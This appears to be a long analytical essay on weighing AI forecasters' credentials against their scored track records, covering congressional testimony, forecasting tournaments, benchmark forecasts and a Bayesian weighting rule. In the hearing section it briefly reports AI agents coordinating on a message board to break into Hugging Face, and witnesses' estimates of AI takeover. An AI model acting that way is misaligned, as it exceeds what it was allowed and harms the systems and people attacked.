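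No known experiment shows people both an AI forecaster's credentials and their scored record, so how people would weigh the two has to be inferred from research on other topics. In the share-price experiments by Önkal and colleagues, students mostly followed the record, while professionals gave the record and the adviser's title about equal weight. If people judge AI forecasters similarly, ordinary readers who saw a clear record would give it more weight than a job title, and officials might behave more like the professionals.

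That inference may not hold, because the share-price records were unusually easy to use. Also, no one in those experiments had a political reason to want a particular share price, whereas a senator may well want a particular answer about AI.

### Who testifies to legislators

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that attack computer systems. The official page, Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), introduces witnesses by name, post and employer, with links to their written testimony. The five witnesses, as listed in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), were:

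- Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president of the cybersecurity firm Dragos
- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) also introduces the witnesses at a June hearing by job title, including a vice president of Google Threat Intelligence and the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum.

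A witness's job is useful information when the witness is reporting facts, because it indicates what they could see. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes Painter's account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. METR had investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises, so Painter's job was a good reason to believe him.

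The same introduction is much less helpful for judging a forecast. Hobbhahn told the senators that leading AI companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Running Apollo Research gives him detailed knowledge of current systems, but the senators can't tell from his job title whether his earlier forecasts were right.

Witnesses occasionally assess earlier forecasts. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told the House subcommittee that one such forecast "was largely on point". That is more relevant than a job title, but Meserole judged the forecast himself and gave no score. He also runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up, so legislators had reason to want an independent assessment.

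Former employees have a different appeal. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from three of them: Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Coxon thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. The companies could not say how big the risk was.

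People who leave a well-paid job and criticise their employer are probably sincere, and they have seen things that outsiders have not, but sincerity and inside knowledge don't make their probabilities accurate. A forecast of a one-in-three chance that AI takes over is also very hard to score, because nobody would be scoring forecasts after a takeover. These people can build a relevant track record only by forecasting other questions.

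### How officials weigh evidence and its source

Several experiments have tested how officials use evidence, though none concerned AI. Eva Vivalt, Aidan Coville and Sampada KC asked policymakers at development-bank workshops to choose between programmes backed by different evidence. The policymakers would accept an effect on school enrolment 6.3 percentage points smaller to get a programme that a local expert recommended, which is more than the entire effect of most real programmes.

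Preferring the expert's choice can be reasonable, because a local expert may know that a programme that worked in one district would fail in the next. But this preference shows how much measured performance officials will give up for a trusted person's endorsement. An AI forecaster with excellent scores but no such endorsement could struggle to win their trust.

Officials' politics also affect how they interpret evidence. When Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures, the politicians tended to misread those that contradicted their existing attitudes. Giving them more evidence strengthened the influence of those attitudes. A table of Brier scores might therefore do little to persuade a senator who already opposes regulation.

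The most encouraging result comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the study shows that the information changed what governments did, which is a much stricter test than whether officials listened. However, reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, unlike AI policy.

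### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo's reputation began with an unscored record. *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 story of AI progress, impressed readers because so much of it came true. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately corrected himself. The US had restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before the story's date of mid-2024. AI had beaten people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than the story predicted, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda had not appeared. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, said more cautiously in 2025 that "a number of his predictions proved prescient".

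OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, and Alexander suggests the post was the reason. If so, a good informal track record earned him a credential, which then became the usual way to introduce him. Axios' *First look* (2026) and a Lawfare podcast description both call him a former OpenAI researcher, but neither explains why OpenAI hired him.

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, they gave several reasons to take it seriously, including "experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". In his introduction, Alexander added that Eli Lifland, a co-author, was a superforecaster who ranked first in a RAND forecasting initiative, and that the firm of another team member, Jonas Vollmer, had invested early in Anthropic. Alexander also wrote that he hoped his "celebrity" would draw attention to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood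 actor who appears beside an expert on famine.

The Senate speech relied on fewer of these. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, reproduces the five minutes he spoke for.

| Ground for trust | Launch of the scenario, 2025 | Spoken testimony, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Former employer | Experience at OpenAI | Part of his job at OpenAI was to forecast AI |
| Past forecasts | The 2021 post | One, that AI systems' reasoning would become harder to read |
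| Scores | Lifland's ranking | None |
| Other support | Trends, war games and expert feedback | The Hugging Face incident, and two quotations from an OpenAI researcher |

He mentioned neither the 2021 post nor *AI 2027*, and he referred to an earlier forecast only once, briefly. He said that for the past few years people could follow an AI's thinking by reading the reasoning it wrote out, but that this seemed to be ending, "as I predicted it would". He did not say when he had made the prediction or how confident he had been, so a senator could not have graded it.

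He did offer a new forecast with a date and a probability, a 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. It still lacked criteria for deciding when that has happened. Six weeks later, his team moved its forecasts to earlier dates, so a senator relying on his figure would soon have been out of date.

Leaving out his record may have been wise. The incident was recent, everyone in the room had heard of it, and Engagious had found that it persuaded people who were not swayed by famous names. Mentioning *AI 2027* would also have invited questions about its pace, because events in 2025 had moved more slowly than it predicted. But without the record, the senators had little more than a former employer's name to distinguish his forecast from anyone else's.

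Kokotajlo has attracted attention in government. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Vance said so in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. More than a year later, according to Roll Call, President Trump was still urging restraint in regulating AI so that America could compete with China.

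His influence on decisions is harder to find. At the Senate hearing he recommended that AI companies be much more transparent and cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. The day before the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had announced a bill to make companies liable for damage done by recklessly designed agents, so the testimony can't have persuaded him to propose it.

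The other senators' positions also seem to have had little to do with the forecast, since a senator could hold any of them while fully accepting Kokotajlo's 50%. Liu reports that they responded to the prospect of AI building AI by arguing about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, described the choice as "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate freely.

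AI companies also had access to policymakers outside the hearing. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, but OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The day before the hearing, AI executives met privately with Trump and the Speaker of the House and signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Counting appearances at hearings would therefore miss much of how companies reach policymakers. The private meeting doesn't prove that the executives had more influence than the witnesses, since nobody knows what the president would have done without it.

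New York's council went further to hear Kokotajlo. It subpoenaed him, which Gioino calls a rarity, and for the first time since 2022 it called all 51 members to a hearing. Here too, the speaker had proposed her AI bills before the witnesses spoke. Gioino's headline quotes a vivid line that Kokotajlo had also used in the Senate, that companies may be fixing safety problems with "duct tape that will fall off later". The line contains no dated prediction that anyone could check.

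Legislators who have already chosen a policy may invite witnesses who support it, much as the television producers Tetlock described booked confident pundits. An invitation to testify then shows that the witness is useful to the committee chair. The testimony might still matter later if it wins over undecided members. Showing that would take an experiment like the Brazilian one, or at least a record of how members intended to vote before and after the testimony.

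### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton's case is almost the reverse, because his credentials are among the best in AI and his best-known forecast failed. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2025, when Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

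His explanation is partly fair. Reading scans is one part of a radiologist's work, and AI has become good at it. But his 2016 advice was about training people for the whole job, and following it would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. "Completely obvious" sounds like a probability of 95% or more, so the miss counts heavily against him.

One forecast is a very short record, but Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast is some evidence that he expects technical progress to change the world faster than it does, so it is a reason to be wary of his dates. His present warnings are mainly that AI may surpass people and escape their control. The forecast is weaker evidence about whether people could control a system more intelligent than they are, because that doesn't depend on when such a system arrives.

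Most audiences probably never weigh a forecaster's track record. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) introduces Hinton as "a Nobel and Turing laureate" when describing his July 2025 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, eight years after his radiology forecast, for his research on neural networks, not for his forecasting.

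Introductions that mention only Kokotajlo's former employer or Hinton's prizes leave out their forecasting records, which are the strongest reason to listen to Kokotajlo and a reason for caution about Hinton. No poll or experiment has measured whether people who hear Hinton's warnings know about his failed 2016 forecast, or whether learning of it would change their minds. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that it might change their minds if the same news story mentioned it, but probably wouldn't if readers had to look it up.

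Policymakers listen to him. Dong writes that scientists and officials from several countries "nodded gravely" in Shanghai. Yet Dong sees a "profound paradox" behind the apparent agreement, as participants identify the same risks at conference after conference.

A clearer test came in 2024, when Hinton supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Hinton may have helped win votes in the legislature, but many other people lobbied on both sides, so we can't tell from the outcome how much his support mattered. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, opposed the bill, so Newsom couldn't use the prize to choose between them.

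## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately so far?

On tests of what AI can do, the forecasters who expected fast progress have usually come closest, so AI experts have done better than superforecasters. The leaders of AI companies may have done better than either, although nobody has scored all three groups on the same questions. The ranking is different for other outcomes. Almost everyone underestimated how much money AI companies would earn, while people who expected little effect on the wider economy have been right so far.

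### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

The most careful comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They deliberated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions, according to Hadshar.

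By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
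| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Mean** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Neither group did well. If we treat these figures as forecasts on four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

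The experts were clearly less wrong, but the four questions about AI are limited evidence because their outcomes weren't independent. Better language models raised all of the scores. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together, which assumes independence, makes the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four questions effectively count as one, the ratio is only about three.

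Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason the overall results were so close is that the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

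Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They may have chosen their field because they believed in it, or come to believe in it after they joined. That optimism would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology, so the AI specialists' better results don't necessarily show that they understood AI better.

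Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, although predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks.

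Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining several people's forecasts would therefore have helped far more than working out which group to trust. Even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation, though there was weak evidence that they beat a forecast of no change.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views on long-term risks, such as human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so we can't yet use the tournament's results to judge whose fears about 2100 to take seriously. A better test of longer forecasts will come in 2030, when more questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

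Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) judged their forecasts overall "just right". Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that the pattern was different for other measures. The XPT's benchmark results therefore fit a wider pattern of underestimation, but that pattern mostly concerns benchmarks in the years since language models took off.

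### Benchmark scores since 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast AI's progress over the next year. It recruited 421 participants, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the participants as fairly junior. While 73% had some experience in AI, four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that its effects would be extremely bad at more than 10%.

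These people already expected a lot from AI, and their median forecasts for 2025 were much better than the XPT's had been.

| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
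| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of timing. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents could start from the new score. The RE-Bench result is also a little uncertain because it covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems. But progress was clearly fast, and the AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted during the year that an OpenAI model had already beaten the median human expert.

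Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents wrote and concluded that many had not extended the existing trend. Some also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. A better understanding of the technology wouldn't have corrected this second mistake, which was about how companies behave.

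Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the tests measure what matters for AGI, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't settle whether they do.

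LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, began in June 2025 and has a more distinguished membership. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so it has no overall score yet, but AI has already surpassed several of its forecasts.

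In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

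A reader's comment on the article makes that jump look less dramatic. The hard section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three different problems. Still, the forecast was much too low. Todd, a member of the panel, puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

AI also improved faster on FrontierMath than most forecasters expected. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have essentially mastered the test by the end of 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most and forecast scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

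The panel's eighth round of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model (timing from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Todd had forecast about six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track.

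Many informed people kept guessing low, and Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. First, progress sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. Second, he misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, and five doublings take it from 2% to 64%. A test on which AI scores 2% may therefore be much closer to being solved than it looks.

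### Open mathematical problems

Forecasts about mathematical discovery were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

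A single median can't be scored as a probability because it doesn't show what chance the researchers gave to 2026. But if the September solution holds up, the median was almost 30 years too late for an event less than two years away, which suggests that most of them thought a solution that soon was very unlikely. Researchers' dates had already proved unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

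LEAP's experts were less far off. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Their figure for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

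Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, though this is a single bold forecast that proved correct.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. LEAP members who gave high probabilities often cited this statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. OpenAI announced its solution 20 months later, so Hassabis was slightly early and wrong about the company. If the solution is correct, the panelists who believed him still did better on this question than those who didn't.

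### Revenue, jobs and public concern

Benchmarks are easy to forecast in that they have clear scores and a visible trend. The table lists some forecasts of what AI would do outside benchmarks.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
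| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP members | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem, 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | 0.6% |

Even the optimists underestimated revenue. The AI Digest had given its respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But this explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew 4.8 times.

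Todd, an optimist, forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. In October he thought this was the only one of his forecasts that might turn out too high.

Cautious forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But the deadlines for the most dramatic predictions about jobs haven't passed. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk agreed with a post that said AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend. Both the sceptics and many of the optimists predicted a small effect in 2026, so the result doesn't yet favour either group.

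Forecasters most clearly overestimated public concern. The AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, but it barely moved. A few forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. The AI Futures Project made the same mistake in *AI 2027* and in August 2026 called it the scenario's biggest error. People who spend a lot of time thinking about AI may overestimate how much other people think about it.

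The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.) The respondents had predicted models' test scores well, but were much worse at predicting what those scores would lead to, or at least what OpenAI would say about it.

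### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has an unusual track record because it gave a dated scenario with many measurable details. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they reported a pace of 65%, meaning that progress the scenario fitted into 12 months was taking about 18. They reported 75% in July, which implies 16 months, and 70–90% in their August update, which implies 13 to 17.

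The two authors graded their own predictions. They published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anybody can check them, but grading involves many choices. The February figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%, so on that occasion they chose the method that made them look worse.

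Other choices favored the scenario. In August they left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Old predictions do become less useful for judging the current pace, but a track record should keep them so that a forecaster's early mistakes still count.

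The scenario's grade on METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the authors' intended model, but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so I would count 66% as the scenario's public record and 104% as evidence about the model.

Some of the scenario's details were close to what happened. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Agents that could book a trip or order food appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, as the scenario had described.

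The scenario showed what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. A grade of 75% therefore suggests that the scenario was too fast, but it doesn't show that their own forecasts were equally wrong.

The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the *AI 2027* scenario did much worse on real work. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that AI could handle in the scenario were 111 times as long as those it handled inside OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave tasks 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' data did. The gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October 2026.

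These ratios undermine the step in the argument from long tasks on a test to AI that can run a research project. On that step, the scenario's record is much weaker than a pace of 75% suggests. The ratios don't prove that the scenario got METR's benchmark wrong, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task.

### Company leaders

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, which covers about 18 months, superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months.

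The AI Forecast Ledger gives a much less flattering picture. Three of the four misses it had recorded by September 2026 belong to company leaders:

- Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The two accounts differ mainly in how they treat lateness. A prediction that comes true six months late is a miss on the AI Forecast Ledger but a fairly good forecast under Todd's rule, which is more sensible for many purposes. A government that prepared for capable AI agents in 2025 and got them in 2026 would be better off than one that had planned for 2035.

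But a forecast that is "slightly too fast" can be off by years when it covers a longer period. By Todd's rule, things take between one and three times as long as the leaders say. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The end of 2027 was then three years away, so if Todd's rule held, the date could be as late as the end of 2033. In early 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI at about that time.

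The company leaders also disagree too much to be graded as a group, so a listener who trusts them still has to decide which one to believe. In December 2024, Musk wrote that the probability of AI being more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030 was "~100%". In August 2025, Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away.

I would treat Todd's ranking as a reasonable guess. He chose which predictions to include, and he compared the leaders' informal remarks with other people's formal forecasts. Progress also sped up during the period, which makes anyone who always says "very soon" look good. Only a slowdown would distinguish those people from the ones who read the trend correctly. His account is more credible because he included his own forecasts and found them too slow.

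*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most LEAP forecasts "fall far short" of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence. One widely quoted contrast needs care because the institute first misdescribed the result. It reported that experts gave a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, but *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best matched events. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose that answer might think rapid progress almost impossible. The institute corrected its wording, but the answers still can't be graded as probabilities of rapid progress.

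### What skill, expertise and inside access added

General forecasting skill helped across many subjects in the XPT, where superforecasters matched experts who were answering questions in their own fields. But that skill didn't help them foresee what language models would do, probably because they were used to expecting slow change, which works well in geopolitics but misled them here. This limits how much weight the title of superforecaster should carry on AI questions.

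Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have, as good forecasters should after a bad miss, though they also had further to move. LEAP asks its members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median year for AI that can manage eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050.

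The AI Digest survey gives another hint that skill carries over. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. But Epoch AI picked them as examples, so their ranks don't show how people with good records did on average.

Domain expertise improved benchmark forecasts, but they still greatly underestimated progress. Experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of LEAP's comparable forecasts, which put them closer to the truth on the benchmarks where scores have risen fastest. Yet the conference authors, who were also experts, didn't expect a major mathematical breakthrough until the 2050s.

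Forecasters' type of expertise seems to make little difference to what they predict about AI. LEAP compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on every question about the pace of AI. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. These panelists don't fit the common picture of sceptical economists and excited engineers.

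The evidence on inside access is the thinnest. Hassabis's remark about mathematics was worth listening to, and people who run AI companies can see results months before anyone else. But if access made the leaders bolder, their employees would probably be bolder too, and LEAP's industry members made much the same forecasts as its academics. Only 20 of those 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the average could hide a real difference. The institute could check by scoring those 20 separately on questions about the coming year, where knowledge of unreleased models should help most.

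## How much should a track record count against a credential?

A record should outweigh a credential once it covers a few dozen unrelated questions of the same kind as the one at issue. Few AI forecasters have such a record, because most of their resolved questions all depend on the pace of AI progress. People also want forecasts about politics and about decades ahead, and a record of predicting next year's test scores is much weaker evidence for those.

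### The weighting rule

A listener can treat the credential as a starting estimate of a forecaster's skill and the record as data that revises it. Let a forecaster's edge be the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's own, so that a positive edge means beating the crowd. Then

expected edge = *w* × observed edge + (1 − *w*) × edge expected from the credential

*w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of independent questions in the record, and *k* is the variance of luck on a single question divided by the variance of true skill between people. When *n* equals *k*, the record and the credential should get equal weight. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if luck and skill are both normally distributed. It also assumes the forecaster did not pick easy questions.

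Suppose, for illustration, that luck makes a forecaster's edge vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that true skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.03. Then *k* = 0.15² ÷ 0.03² = 25, and a record of 40 independent questions gets a weight of 40 ÷ (40 + 25), or 0.62.

Suppose a prizewinner has no track record, and the prize justifies an expected edge of 0.01. An unknown forecaster starts with an expected edge of zero but has beaten the crowd by 0.03 over those 40 questions. The unknown's expected edge is now 0.615 × 0.03, or about 0.018, so the listener should prefer the unknown.

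The figure of 0.15 suits a forecaster whose probabilities typically differ from the crowd's by about 15 percentage points. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, shows that the standard deviation of luck in the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores on one question can't exceed the typical difference between their probabilities. Luck could therefore be twice as large for someone who differs from the crowd by 30 points, in which case *k* would rise to 100 and the weight on 40 questions would fall to 0.29. A bold forecaster then needs a longer record to earn the same trust, unless true skill also varies more among bold forecasters.

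A true edge of 0.03 over the crowd is large. Even a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would have that edge only if the crowd's probabilities were typically off by about 17 points (0.17² ≈ 0.03). Yet a short record can easily miss it. The edge reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance when

*n* = (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 96

and even then luck will hide it half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 196 independent questions. A listener who has to choose between two forecasters today needn't wait for that, because the rule gives partial weight to partial evidence.

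Winning a forecasting contest can be weak evidence of skill. The mathematics department at York held a contest to predict the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, and MacKay won by 0.002, ahead of a runner-up who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin exceeds 0.02, so the win was probably luck.

### What a credential is worth before any record

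*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects 89 correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their traits. More educated forecasters were slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.13 in one sample and 0.03 in another. For the h-index, which measures how many widely cited papers a researcher has written, the correlations were 0.15 and zero.

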